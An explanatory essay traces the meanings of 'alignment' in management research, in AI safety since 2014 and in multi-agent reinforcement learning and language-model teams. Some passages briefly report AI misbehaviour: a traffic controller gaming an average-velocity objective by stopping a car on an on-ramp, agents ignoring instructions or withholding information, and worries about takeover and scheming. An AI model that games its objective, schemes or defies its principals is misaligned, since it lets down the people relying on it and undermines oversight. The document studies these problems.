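Someone who knew both numbers would refuse only the last job, and the firm would make £30 on average. But the managers can't confer, and the firm takes a job only if both of them sign the order form. If they always sign, the average is £20. If each signs only on good news (a price of £100 or a cost of £20), the firm takes only the best job, and the average is again £20. They do best if one signs only on good news and the other always signs, which gives an average of £25. They would also have to agree in advance who does which.

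No bonus can improve on £25. Paying each manager 1% or 10% of the profit doesn't change the ranking of these rules, because the managers already want the highest profit and the sales manager still wouldn't know what the work will cost. A different form would help. If it needs only one signature and each manager signs only on good news, the firm takes the three profitable jobs and refuses the fourth, for the full £30. With other numbers, the managers might have to talk to each other, and the firm would have to decide whether the conversation was worth the time.

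A team can fail even when its information isn't scattered, as the coin-tossing couriers showed. In the comments on his blog post *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, Foss (2010) points out that perfect rationality would not help in such a case, because it gives the players no reason to prefer one successful combination of choices to another. Camerer and Knez, in *Coordination, Organizational Boundaries and Fads in Business Practices*, similarly argue that people's expectations may fail to converge even when nobody has an incentive to free-ride. They describe such expectations as not "properly aligned". This is another use of the word, in which people's expectations of one another have to match.

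Foss complains that many textbooks call coordination and motivation the two basic problems of economic organization but spend 95% of their space on motivation. Some of his readers defended that emphasis. One argued that restricting people's discretion has no advantage over simply telling them what to do unless their interests conflict with the team's. The two managers fit this argument, since they would gladly use the new form without anyone enforcing it. The argument explains why economists who study contracts and authority concentrate on conflicts of interest, but a firm that is still using the old form has just as large a coordination problem.

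### Aligning interests and aligning actions

Organization researchers make much the same distinction when they study alliances between companies. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) notes that some studies put the failure rate of alliances well above 50%, and that researchers mostly attribute these failures to partners' conflicting interests. The paper calls this a failure of cooperation, which depends on an "alignment of interests", and contrasts it with coordination, the "alignment and adjustment of the partners' actions". Because both descriptions use the word "alignment", a report that two companies are "well aligned" could refer to their interests or their actions.

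This distinction concerns what has to match, whereas the one between vertical and horizontal alignment concerns whose interests or actions they are. Combining them gives four cases:

| | Interests match | Actions fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | A courier's bonus rises with what the firm earns | A factory's schedule carries out the head office's plan |
| Horizontal | Two partners share profits so that neither gains by cheating | Two partners deliver compatible parts at the right time |

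The two kinds of failure have different causes and remedies. When interests conflict, a partner may contribute less than it promised or take more than its share. Gulati and colleagues list contracts, monitoring, concern for reputation and trust as possible remedies. When the partners' actions don't fit together, they may leave out a crucial task, send resources to the wrong place or produce incompatible parts. This can happen because managers overlook how tasks depend on one another, or because the partners have different working cultures or routines that are hard to change. Clearer roles, shared conventions and people who keep the two sides in touch can help, but a penalty clause probably won't if nobody has noticed that a task is missing.

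It can be difficult to tell from a firm's choice of partner whether it is worried about cheating or about coordination. Firms often prefer partners they have worked with before, and researchers usually take this as a sign that they trust those partners not to cheat. Gulati and colleagues point out that some of the criteria firms use to choose partners may instead reflect concerns about coordination. For example, a firm may return to an old partner because the two already know how to work together.

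Researchers still use these terms in different ways. Economists often use "coordination failure" to mean that people don't contribute to a joint effort, which Gulati and colleagues would call a cooperation problem. In *Collaboration, coordination, and cooperation among organizations*, Castañer and Oliveira argue that recent attempts to redefine such terms were premature because nobody had first systematically examined how researchers were using them.

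### Coordination neglect

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argue that people often fail to plan for coordination. To organize a task, people have to divide it and then put the pieces back together, but their intuitive theories of organizing concentrate on the dividing, which the paper calls "partition focus". Heath and Staudenmayer also describe "component focus", a tendency to improve single parts of a closely connected whole, especially by investing in specialists. When people do try to combine the pieces, they communicate too little, because they find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. Specialists in different fields have even more trouble understanding one another.

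One of their cases is the US Navy's campaign against German submarines in 1942 and 1943. *Coordination Neglect* (Croshere, 2022), an engineering company's blog post, retells it for managers who get poor results "despite an apparent team alignment". Nearly everyone in the Navy wanted to sink submarines. American officers studied the more successful British and brought back designs for equipment such as depth-charge launchers, but they overlooked the central office where the British collected reports of submarine positions and used them to direct ships. In May 1943 the Navy created a similar unit, the Tenth Fleet. The Navy had sunk 36 submarines in the previous 18 months, and it sank 75 in the next six.

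The case is a good example of people who shared an aim but lacked coordination. It is weaker evidence of how much the new unit achieved, because the Allies also gained escort ships and long-range aircraft around then. The Tenth Fleet could also overrule other commanders in the Atlantic, so the Navy had changed who was in charge as well as how information travelled.

Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) later tested coordination neglect in two experiments, reported in *The team scaling fallacy*. They knew of no earlier published test. In the first experiment, 267 business students in teams of two or four copied a 50-piece Lego figure. Team members could look at the model only during a planning period, one person at a time, so they had to share what they had seen. Another 178 students estimated how many person-minutes the teams would need, with a bonus for accuracy. The second experiment used a 188-piece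 set, and both outsiders and team members made estimates for each team size.

| Person-minutes of work | Team of two | Team of four | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: actual | 36.3 | 52.6 | 16.3 |
| First experiment: outsiders' estimate | 22.9 | 30.1 | 7.1 |
| Second experiment: actual | 72.4 | 111.5 | 39.1 |
| Second experiment: outsiders' estimate | 50.0 | 47.1 | −2.9 |
| Second experiment: members' estimate | 34.1 | 42.8 | 8.8 |

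Everyone underestimated the work, especially for the larger teams. This difference was barely statistically significant in the first experiment but large in the second. When outsiders in the second experiment were asked to explain their estimates, 54% mentioned an advantage of larger teams and 38% mentioned a disadvantage. Those who gave more weight to the advantages also tended to underestimate the extra work more. Staats and colleagues found the same bias in the records of a software company, where experienced professionals made the estimates.

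Coordination probably explains much of the extra work, but larger teams can also waste effort because some members do less or quarrel. The experiments did not separate these causes. They show that people underestimate how much efficiency a team loses overall as it grows, and coordination neglect is one plausible reason.

Neither the theory nor the experiments document people confusing the two kinds of alignment, which would mean reasoning that team members' actions will fit together because the members want the same thing. The students who made estimates in the Lego experiments didn't have to think about the members' aims. They gave too little weight to the work of combining the pieces, which is a bias of attention. Foss, and Gulati and colleagues, likewise complain that scholars neglect coordination, but they don't show that scholars mistake it for a match of interests.

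The bias could still make the confusion more likely, since a manager who isn't thinking about how the pieces fit together has little reason to ask whether "the team is aligned" covers it. An experiment could test for the confusion by giving two groups of managers the same description of a project and telling only one group that the team is "aligned on its goals". If this lowered that group's predictions of missed handovers and incompatible parts by more than shared goals actually reduce them, the managers would be treating agreement on goals as evidence of coordination.

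## How did "alignment" become the name for making AI do what people want?

"Alignment" took on this meaning in 2014, when researchers who worried about very capable AI systems wanted a better term than "Friendly AI". They meant a vertical relation, in which the machine has to fit what people want. Within ten years the word had also become the name of a research field and of a stage in chatbot training, as well as a selling point for commercial products. Researchers still disagree about whether an aligned AI has to do the right thing or only try to.

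### A forerunner in 2002

Shapiro and Shachter's *User-Agent Value Alignment* (2002) starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, with a person as the principal and a piece of technology as the agent. The two have different "value structures", so the person has to give the agent suitable incentives. Daniel Shapiro had studied management science and AI, according to *Daniel Shapiro*, a profile from the systems engineering research centre SERC.

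An employer and an employee can usually describe a job in the same terms, but a machine may lack those terms because it can perceive and do only a few things. Suppose a customer wants a delivery robot to bring a vase unbroken, and the robot can detect jolts but not cracks. Rewarding it for a smooth ride will work as long as only jolts break vases. If the robot can also break a vase without detecting anything, a reward based only on jolts won't prevent that.

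Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that are necessary for a user to trust such an agent, and proved that it is always possible to create them. Their proof gives a way to do so. They also drew distinctions that let a user rank how well an agent is likely to behave. As with the courier's bonus, the agent was supposed to serve the user even though its values differed from the user's.

The paper had little influence, with only 18 citations in one later tally. Nobody seems to have investigated why. It was one of ten papers in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, the proceedings of a small symposium that also covered car software and learning in primates. Shapiro's next project also used a different label. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (2003), Shapiro and Gervasio wanted an agent's choices to be "consistent with those of the human user".

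No evidence shows that the people who adopted the word in 2014 had read the 2002 paper, but later work used the same framing. Hadfield-Menell (2021) titled his doctoral thesis *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. LaCroix now defines value misalignment by two conditions familiar to economists: someone has specified the AI's objective wrongly, or the person and the AI have different information.

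### Who chose the word in 2014?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, used to use the term "Friendly AI". A commenter on Language Log recalled that the phrase confused people because its intended meaning was quite different from its plain one. MIRI's papers had occasionally described AI as aligned with human values, but this was just one of many wordings they used.

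Rob Bensinger of MIRI later checked when the institute switched terms. Drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November, although they had included phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the change. Between those dates, on 14 November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for AI that is "provably aligned with human values" and wrote of "the value alignment problem" in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short comment on the website Edge (Russell, 2014).

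Russell worried about objectives that leave something out. As with King Midas, he wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective restrains it. A delivery system that minimizes only travel time, for example, may waste fuel, damage the van or endanger pedestrians.

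MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), on 23 December. The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition requires more than obedience or good intentions, since the goals have to be good for people and the system has to pursue them reliably.

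People disagree about who proposed the word. Bensinger remembers Russell suggesting it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. In another account, Bensinger picked it up from the Edge comment. In an article on the subject, Yudkowsky credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But someone who asked Russell at an event reported that he denied naming the problem, and someone else remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field.

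These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Russell could have suggested "value alignment", a phrase already in the title of the 2002 paper, without thinking that he had named "the alignment problem". The dates don't settle the question, because a switch between 23 October and 20 November fits both a private suggestion and the Edge comment. Most of the other evidence is people's recollections, and Russell's denial is second-hand.

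His phrase spread quickly. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, published in April 2015, the interviewer asked him what "provably aligned" meant. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the noun phrase "AI alignment" to slightly later, about 2016, in work on the risks of advanced AI.

### Bensinger's objection to "value alignment"

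Bensinger says MIRI left out the word "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching an AI what to value was the whole problem. The 2014 agenda treats teaching values as one of several topics, including how an agent should reason and how it can tolerate its programmers' mistakes.

Bensinger also objected that "value alignment" can suggest that humans and AI systems both have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together. On that reading, an AI that adopted its user's priorities would be a success, and so would an AI that talked the user into adopting its own, as the courier did with Station Road.

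Russell meant that a machine should act on its owner's preferences, whether or not it shares them. In another piece for Edge, he described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot learns that the owner wants coffee in some circumstances, but it doesn't learn to want coffee itself.

The word "values" also caused confusion. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that values ordinarily means what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, whereas he uses it in the technical sense of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He recommends speaking of human preferences instead.

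Bensinger warned about a possible misreading but didn't cite anyone who had made it. Some researchers have since deliberately described alignment as two-way. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 articles, concludes that "value alignment is two-way" and defines it as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents.

Part of this is sensible, since people do have to learn how to instruct a system, when to rely on it and how to correct it, and none of that makes their wishes negotiable. But "two-way" covers both a user who has learned to give clearer instructions and a user who has given up on what they wanted. Leaving out "value" doesn't fix this, because "the AI and its user are aligned" is just as symmetrical. "We aligned the AI with its user" is better because it at least makes clear which of them changed.

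### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, used to write about "the control problem". He changed his terminology in 2017 after Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" in an email discussion. Bensinger suggested the term for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the second principal–agent problem, the one between developers and the AI they build. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

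Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best. Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples because they believe H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because they are trying to do whatever H wants (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading), even though buying apples is not what H wants (the *de re* reading). An aligned assistant would also consider asking first, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and might misjudge that too.

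The definition therefore leaves out competence. According to Christiano, teaching the assistant more about H's tastes would make it better but not more aligned. The definition also leaves out whether H's wishes are good. Christiano defines the alignment problem as how to get an AI to try to do the right thing, and he treats working out what is right as a separate problem. He accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he thinks the problems it would add are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

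He also calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what "trying" means for an AI, and he warns against assuming that a system's motives match its training objective. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but few people try to maximize theirs. "What H wants" is even harder to define, and he considers clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

By the time of his interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano was calling this property "intent alignment". The separate label was useful partly because he had also used "alignment" more broadly. His undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*, uses the term for systems that "robustly advance human interests". In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some traction.

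Value alignment asks something else, namely whether the AI's objectives match human values. The couriers show how the two can come apart, and how both differ from getting the job done:

| Case | Trying to do what the principal wants? | Objectives match human values? | Principal gets what they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Yes | Can't tell | No |
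| A courier helps a dishonest dispatcher open and resell parcels | Yes | No | Yes |
| A courier secretly returns those parcels to their owners | No | Yes, on this point | No |
| A courier who cares only about pay is careful because of a bonus | Yes, while the bonus lasts | No | Nine times in ten |

The last case exposes another gap in Christiano's definition, which leaves out the agent's reason for trying. The courier will stop trying if someone else offers more.

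Not everyone separates the terms like this. LaCroix treats "value alignment" and "AI alignment" as names for the same problem. Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, uses "value alignment" to cover doing what people intend, what they prefer, what is in their best interest or what is morally right. Intent alignment is then one kind of value alignment, so a claim of "value alignment" may mean only that a system follows the user's intentions.

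### From a research problem to a product feature

In 2018 "alignment" became the name of a community as well as a problem, when the Alignment Newsletter started in April and the online Alignment Forum in July. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger wrote in his 2021 thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular term for technical work on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. He quotes the passage in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026) and adds that a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

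Krueger attributes much of the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions. It could translate, but a user had to trick it into doing so. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), Krueger describes how a user could type a list that paired "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange" and ended in "Apple", and the model would continue with "Pomme". Further training, called fine-tuning, made it respond to a plain request.

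Researchers called this further training "alignment", and OpenAI's 2022 paper on the method said that untuned models "are not aligned with their users". Krueger points out that the meaning had shifted from getting an AI to *want* to do what people want to getting it to *do* what people want. Jha and colleagues call the newer notion "task reliability" and define it so that a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. By that definition, the assistant who bought apples is misaligned, though Christiano considers that assistant aligned.

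The GPT-3 example shows that a model can be able to follow instructions but not willing to. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning gave the model a motive, because the translations show only what the model did. Christiano's warning about inferring motives from training applies here too.

Fine-tuning also turned a research curiosity into something companies could sell. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes the critic Jessica Dai's complaint that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". In an earlier essay in Reboot, a technology magazine, Dai asks whether the new models are a tool, a toy "or just a product". The same training can make a chatbot more faithful and more profitable, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the work fails its users. Dai's point is that work that sells can take priority over work on long-term harms and crowd it out.

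The academic field now covers more than any of these definitions. AAAI, the association behind the 2002 symposium, gave alignment its own track at its 2025 conference and again at the next one, with Hadfield-Menell among the chairs. The call for papers from AAAI (2025) lists eight topics, including interpretability (understanding how AI models work), governance and the participation of affected communities. It also includes protecting systems from malicious users, so research on stopping a burglar from misusing a model counts as alignment research, even though Christiano's definition treats a model that faithfully helps the burglar as aligned with the burglar.

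A field can reasonably cover more than the property it is named after, just as a conference on heart disease can discuss tobacco taxes. But it is misleading to report progress in the field, such as a better tool for inspecting models, as if the models had become more faithful.

### Complaints about the word, and replies

Some of the argument is about who changed the meaning. Yudkowsky defined AI alignment as the whole research topic of building advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. One critic argued that Christiano had caused confusion by narrowing an established term, and that people should return to the original meaning. Christiano replied that MIRI had often used a narrower sense too, including in its 2014 agenda. He also objected that Yudkowsky's definition would cover almost everyone working on AI, because most of them, including those who simply make it more capable,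 believe they are helping to produce good outcomes.

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, drew on ideas from Tushita Jha and listed six problems that people call "the alignment problem":

- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making AI's reasoning intelligible
- getting AI to solve problems as specified
- protecting human agency
- teaching AI a human "utility function", a complete ranking of what people want
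- ensuring good long-term results for society

Grietzer argues that using a single name for several things encourages people to assume that one of them is the key to the others. For example, one school of thought held that an advanced AI agent would either have learned human values or be motivated to take over. On that view, teaching AI human values would be both necessary and sufficient for a good future. Grietzer replies that people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about, so complete knowledge of someone's values doesn't seem necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because an agent can understand human values without caring about them.

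Several readers defended the word "alignment". One compared it to "ethics", a broad label that still tells you something about a person's work. Another suggested keeping it but adding a more specific term each time. That reader also objected to calling tools "aligned", since an axe has no goals to align with the woodcutter's. Jha answered that a broad term for a family of ideas was fine, but that people were talking past one another. He pointed to a machine-learning workshop that used "alignment" mostly to mean performing tasks reliably.

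The comparison with ethics works for "alignment" as the name of a field, but not for the adjective "aligned". Someone who calls a model aligned is making a claim about how it behaves, whereas someone who says "I study ethics" makes no claim about anyone's behavior.

Jha and colleagues later argued that the meanings compete. They distinguished task reliability from two other ideals, "social judiciousness" (not worsening harmful trends in society) and "takeover avoidance". A system that recommends videos may succeed at getting clicks, as its designers wished, while making its viewers addicted or polarized. Reducing a chatbot's false statements helps limit misinformation, but people who fear a takeover may worry that a more competent system could also scheme more effectively. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating these ideals, so an auditor could test for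 demographic bias when the concern was whether a system can copy itself.

A measure can advance one of the three and set back another, and Jha and colleagues conclude from this that no single ideal can unite them. Such conflicts aren't enough to show that, because a drug can help the heart and harm the liver, and "health" still covers both. It's also unclear how often the conflicts arise. Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how making fewer false statements affects a model's capacity to scheme.

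Krueger argues that confusion over the word "alignment" makes AI seem safer than it is. When a company calls its model aligned, people may assume that someone has verified this, but Krueger says companies are relying on their own impressions of the model. People also treat alignment as all or nothing, although every current model misbehaves sometimes. They may think that a model that behaves as intended would be safe to put in charge, or that methods for today's systems will work on far more intelligent ones. Even an AI that served its principals perfectly could be dangerous if they were a company that cares only about profit, or people planning a coup.

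These confusions all make the technology look better than it is, but only when someone claims that a system *is* aligned. The broad sense also lets a critic call an image generator "misaligned" for drawing a hand with six fingers, which makes an ordinary error sound sinister.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* raises a different problem. Writers on alignment often leave "values" undefined, and companies promise to benefit "humanity" as if everyone wanted the same things. The paper also cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that describing "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival helps the companies building it evade accountability. Krueger is unlikely to agree, since he takes that threat seriously, but he also thinks that loose talk of alignment benefits developers.

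Apart from Bensinger's, these objections are about an AI system and the people or society it is supposed to serve. None of them is about mistaking agreement among several agents for service to a principal. Jha and colleagues do ask researchers to state what they are aligning and with what, and doing so would expose that mistake. For the couriers who agreed on Station Road, the answer is "one courier with the other", which leaves out the dispatcher. But the answer wouldn't show which party had changed its mind, so it wouldn't expose the problem in the case where a courier talked the dispatcher into Station Road.

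## What does "alignment" mean when many artificial agents learn or work together?

When many artificial agents learn together, "alignment" has usually meant that an agent earns more reward exactly when its actions raise the whole system's score. In newer work on teams of language models, "inter-agent misalignment" means that the agents fail to coordinate. A system can be aligned in either sense without doing what its principal wants, because the score may leave out something the principal cares about, or the agents may coordinate well on the wrong task.

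### Private rewards and a shared objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Engineers use many learners because a single learner controlling every agent would have too many combinations of actions to consider. If each of 50 rovers can go to either of two sites, there are more than a quadrillion ways to assign them.

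*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) starts with a "world utility", G, which scores everything a system of agents does. For a group of planetary rovers, G might measure the quality of the scientific data they collect. Each agent tries to increase only its own "private utility". The designer has to choose these private utilities so that agents pursuing them also produce a high G.

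Intuitively, the agents' private utilities should be "aligned" with the global utility G, but it is hard to say exactly what that means. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) uses a traffic example to show that it isn't enough for G to be the sum of the private utilities. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has one stretch where every driver's delay is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and another where the delay is 50 plus the number of drivers. With three drivers on each route, each driver's delay is 30 + 53 = 83, for a total of 498.

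A new road then connects the routes, so that a driver can use both of the stretches that have a low cost when empty. The new road's cost is 10 plus the number of drivers on it. The first driver to switch has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2. But the switch adds 10 to the cost of each of the three drivers on the other route, and the total rises to 524. Other drivers have the same incentive to switch, and they settle with two on each of the three paths. Each driver's cost is now 92, up from 83 before the road opened. This is Braess's paradox, and it occurs even though the total cost is the sum of the drivers' individual costs.

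Tumer and Wolpert therefore adopted a stricter definition. A system is *factored* if a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's private utility if and only if it also raises G. The first driver to switch breaks this condition by saving 2 while adding 26 to the total. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on giving credit to the members of a team, still uses the definition and writes it as a match of signs. If U is the agent's private utility, then for any two actions, 1 and 2, and whatever the teammates are doing,

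sign of (U₁ − U₂) = sign of (G₁ − G₂)

A weaker condition is that any change that benefits *every* agent must also raise G. The traffic example meets this condition because a change that saves every driver money must lower the total. The drivers still end up worse off, however. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* warns that some systems meet the condition but quickly reach the lowest possible G.

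### Three robots and two sites

The simplest factored system gives every agent G itself as its reward. In a large team, however, an agent can hardly detect its own effect on G among everyone else's. A *difference reward* removes much of this noise:

difference reward = G − (what G would be without the agent)

Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born.

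Suppose robots A, B and C can each go to a site worth 10 or a site worth 6, and G is the total value of the sites visited, counting each site once. All three start at the site worth 10, and then C moves to the site worth 6.

| | All three at the first site | C at the second site |
|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 16 |
| C's reward if it gets the value of its own site | 10 | 6 |
| C's reward if visitors split the value of their site | 3.33 | 6 |
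| C's difference reward | 0 | 6 |

The move raises G by 6, but C's reward would fall by 4 if it were the value of C's own site. C's difference reward rises by 6. G and this reward always change by the same amount when C moves, because the term subtracted from G is calculated without C. Splitting each site's value among its visitors also works here, but it would fail if the second site were worth only 3. C's share would then fall from 3.33 to 3, although G would rise from 10 to 13.

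Difference rewards are easier to learn from than G. Suppose A moves to the second site instead and C stays where it is. If every robot receives G, C's reward rises from 10 to 16 although C did nothing. C's difference reward stays at 0, since the team would also score 16 without C. In Tumer and Wolpert's simulations of a computer network, costs per packet of data were up to 32% higher when each router chose its own lowest-cost path than when routers learned from an approximate difference reward.

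Exact alignment with G isn't always best, though. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, simulated teams of 50 agents and found that some slightly misaligned rewards consistently outperformed aligned ones. The misaligned rewards gave each agent a clearer signal of its own effect, and this benefit outweighed the harm from sometimes rewarding actions that lowered G.

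Aligned rewards don't guarantee coordination either. The definition covers changes by one agent at a time, so a factored system can get stuck where no agent can improve G alone but two could improve it together. Suppose the team has only two robots, one at each site, so that G is 16. A crate elsewhere is worth 20 but takes two robots to lift. G would rise to 20 if both robots went to the crate but fall to 10 or 6 if only one did, so neither has a reason to go first. Like the sales and workshop managers, the robots need a way to act together rather than better incentives.

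Researchers now apply the same ideas to teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) lists "Global Alignment" first among its principles for rewarding such agents. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied teams in which several models answer a question and a program called a router picks one answer.

In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise. If both answers are right, the team would do just as well without agent 1, so agent 1's contribution is 0. But a rule that rewards whichever agent the router picks would give it 0.8 on average. If agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, the team's expected score is 0.2, compared with 1 for agent 2 alone. Agent 1's contribution is then −0.8, but the same rule gives it 0. Ben-Gal and Tong proved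 that this rule trains each agent to increase its own expected reward, partly at its competitors' expense, rather than to improve the team's result.

They also trained teams of nine small models on school mathematics problems. In 24 of 30 comparisons, agents that learned from an estimate of their own contribution did better than agents that received the shared reward. In teams of three, where there is less noise from teammates, these estimates gave no clear advantage.

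### Aligned with the written objective

All these methods take G as given. Suppose the second site is a nesting ground, and the designer would count a visit there as a loss of 6. C's move raises the written G from 10 to 16 and C's reward from 0 to 6, but it lowers the total as the designer would count it from 10 to 4. C is perfectly aligned with G but is doing something the designer doesn't want. Giving C a reward it can learn from more easily would only make it start visiting the nesting ground sooner.

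Wolpert and Tumer describe G as "provided" from outside the system, and note that one could declare a country's gross domestic product to be the world utility of its economy. They also point out that an arrangement that raises one G will lower another, such as the negative of the first. The same mathematics could be used to align agents with either G.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the written objective was the average velocity of all the cars, but the true goal was short commutes. A car controlled by the learning system stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. This kept the highway clear and raised the average velocity, but the cars stuck behind it never finished their commutes. Difference rewards based on average velocity would not have helped, because a factored reward increases whenever an agent's action raises the written score.

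Intent fidelity therefore requires both that G match what the principal wants and that the agents succeed in raising G. Factored rewards help only with the second. The courier's bonus had the same limitation, since it rewarded arrivals whether or not the courier drove safely. Wolpert and Lawson compare factored rewards to "incentive compatibility" in economics, where the rules of a scheme make it in people's interest to act as the designer planned.

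### One principal or several

When we use a single G, we also assume that somebody is entitled to set it. This is reasonable for three robots with one owner, but not for cars that carry different passengers through the same junction. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* would call the robots' problem "vertical", because it has one clear principal, and the cars' problem "horizontal", because it has several.

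Researchers working on vertical problems try to give the machine the preferences its principal intends. Where that fails, they look for ways to control the machine so that the principal's preferences still prevail. Research on horizontal problems takes the principals' preferences as given and looks for ways all the parties can do better.

The two kinds of problem call for different abilities. In one of the agenda's examples, a self-driving car wants to cross several busy lanes. Another car might make room, but only if the first commits to moving on instead of staying in its lane. Both cars may already understand their passengers' wishes perfectly, so learning more about those wishes wouldn't help. The first car needs a way to make a promise that the other can rely on. Other horizontal problems involve bargaining, or trust between parties who have a reason to mislead each other.

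The distinction depends on the number of principals, not the number of agents. Three robots with one owner have to coordinate, but nobody has to weigh one owner's wishes against another's. If each robot had a different owner and every owner wanted credit for the richer site, the owners would have to negotiate over what G should be.

Tumer and Wolpert note that the definition of factored rewards places no limit on how much an agent's move may reduce the private utilities of other agents. That is harmless if those utilities are only a designer's tools for raising G. But if each one represents a different person's interests, an agent could raise G at somebody's expense and still count as aligned. Even if every agent is faithful to its own principal, the principals may still do badly as a group.

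### "Inter-agent misalignment" in teams of language models

Many teams of language models divide a job into roles, such as planner, programmer and tester. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, a taxonomy of the ways such teams fail. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories: poor system specification or design, "inter-agent misalignment", and inadequate checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026), which builds a test from MAST's data, explains inter-agent misalignment as agents failing to coordinate because they don't correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions.

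Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a set of reading notes on an early version of the paper, reports that six experts annotated more than 200 recorded runs from seven software frameworks and built the categories from what they found. Their agreement was about 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the experts applied the labels consistently, but not that the labels were well named. The dataset has since grown to 1,642 annotated runs, with a language model helping to label them.

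The early version attributed about 37% of failures to inter-agent misalignment. The latest figure is 32.3%, compared with 44.2% for specification and design and 23.5% for checking. Some sources still use the old figure. For example, *why do multi agent llm systems fail*, a blog post from the company Future AGI, quotes 36.9% next to the new, larger number of runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 32.3% as a result for its own agents, but its full breakdown matches MAST's exactly, so it should not count as a second measurement. All these percentages are shares of the failures that annotators found, not of all runs, and they come from systems built in 2025 or earlier.

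The category contains six kinds of failure:

| Kind of "inter-agent misalignment" | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% |
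| An agent withholds information that others need | 0.8% |

None of these failures is defined by an agent's values. Even as a label for coordination failures, "misalignment" is imprecise, because the two most common kinds, which make up nearly two thirds of the category, could also happen to an agent working alone. MAST puts the failure that looks most like a lack of intent fidelity, disobeying the task's explicit instructions (11.8% of failures), in a different category, specification and design. Someone who looked only at "misalignment" to learn how often agents disregard what people asked for would miss these cases. Even these may be mistakes, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction it was trying to follow.

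*ToMAS* cites other research to support the coordination reading. It reports that agents often fail to combine scattered information even after exchanging messages successfully, and that a simpler system generally outperforms a team of agents with the same budget. Agents with good aims could have either problem.

No published work seems to treat the category as a rate of value failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) comes closest, summarizing it as "communication breakdowns, conflicting objectives, and coordination failures". MAST refers to conflicting *behaviours*, which are different from conflicting objectives because two agents can get in each other's way while pursuing the same goal. But even *The Six Sigma Agent* means objectives that conflict between agents, not with human values. It proposes having several agents do the same work and comparing their answers, which addresses unreliable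 agents more than agents with different goals.

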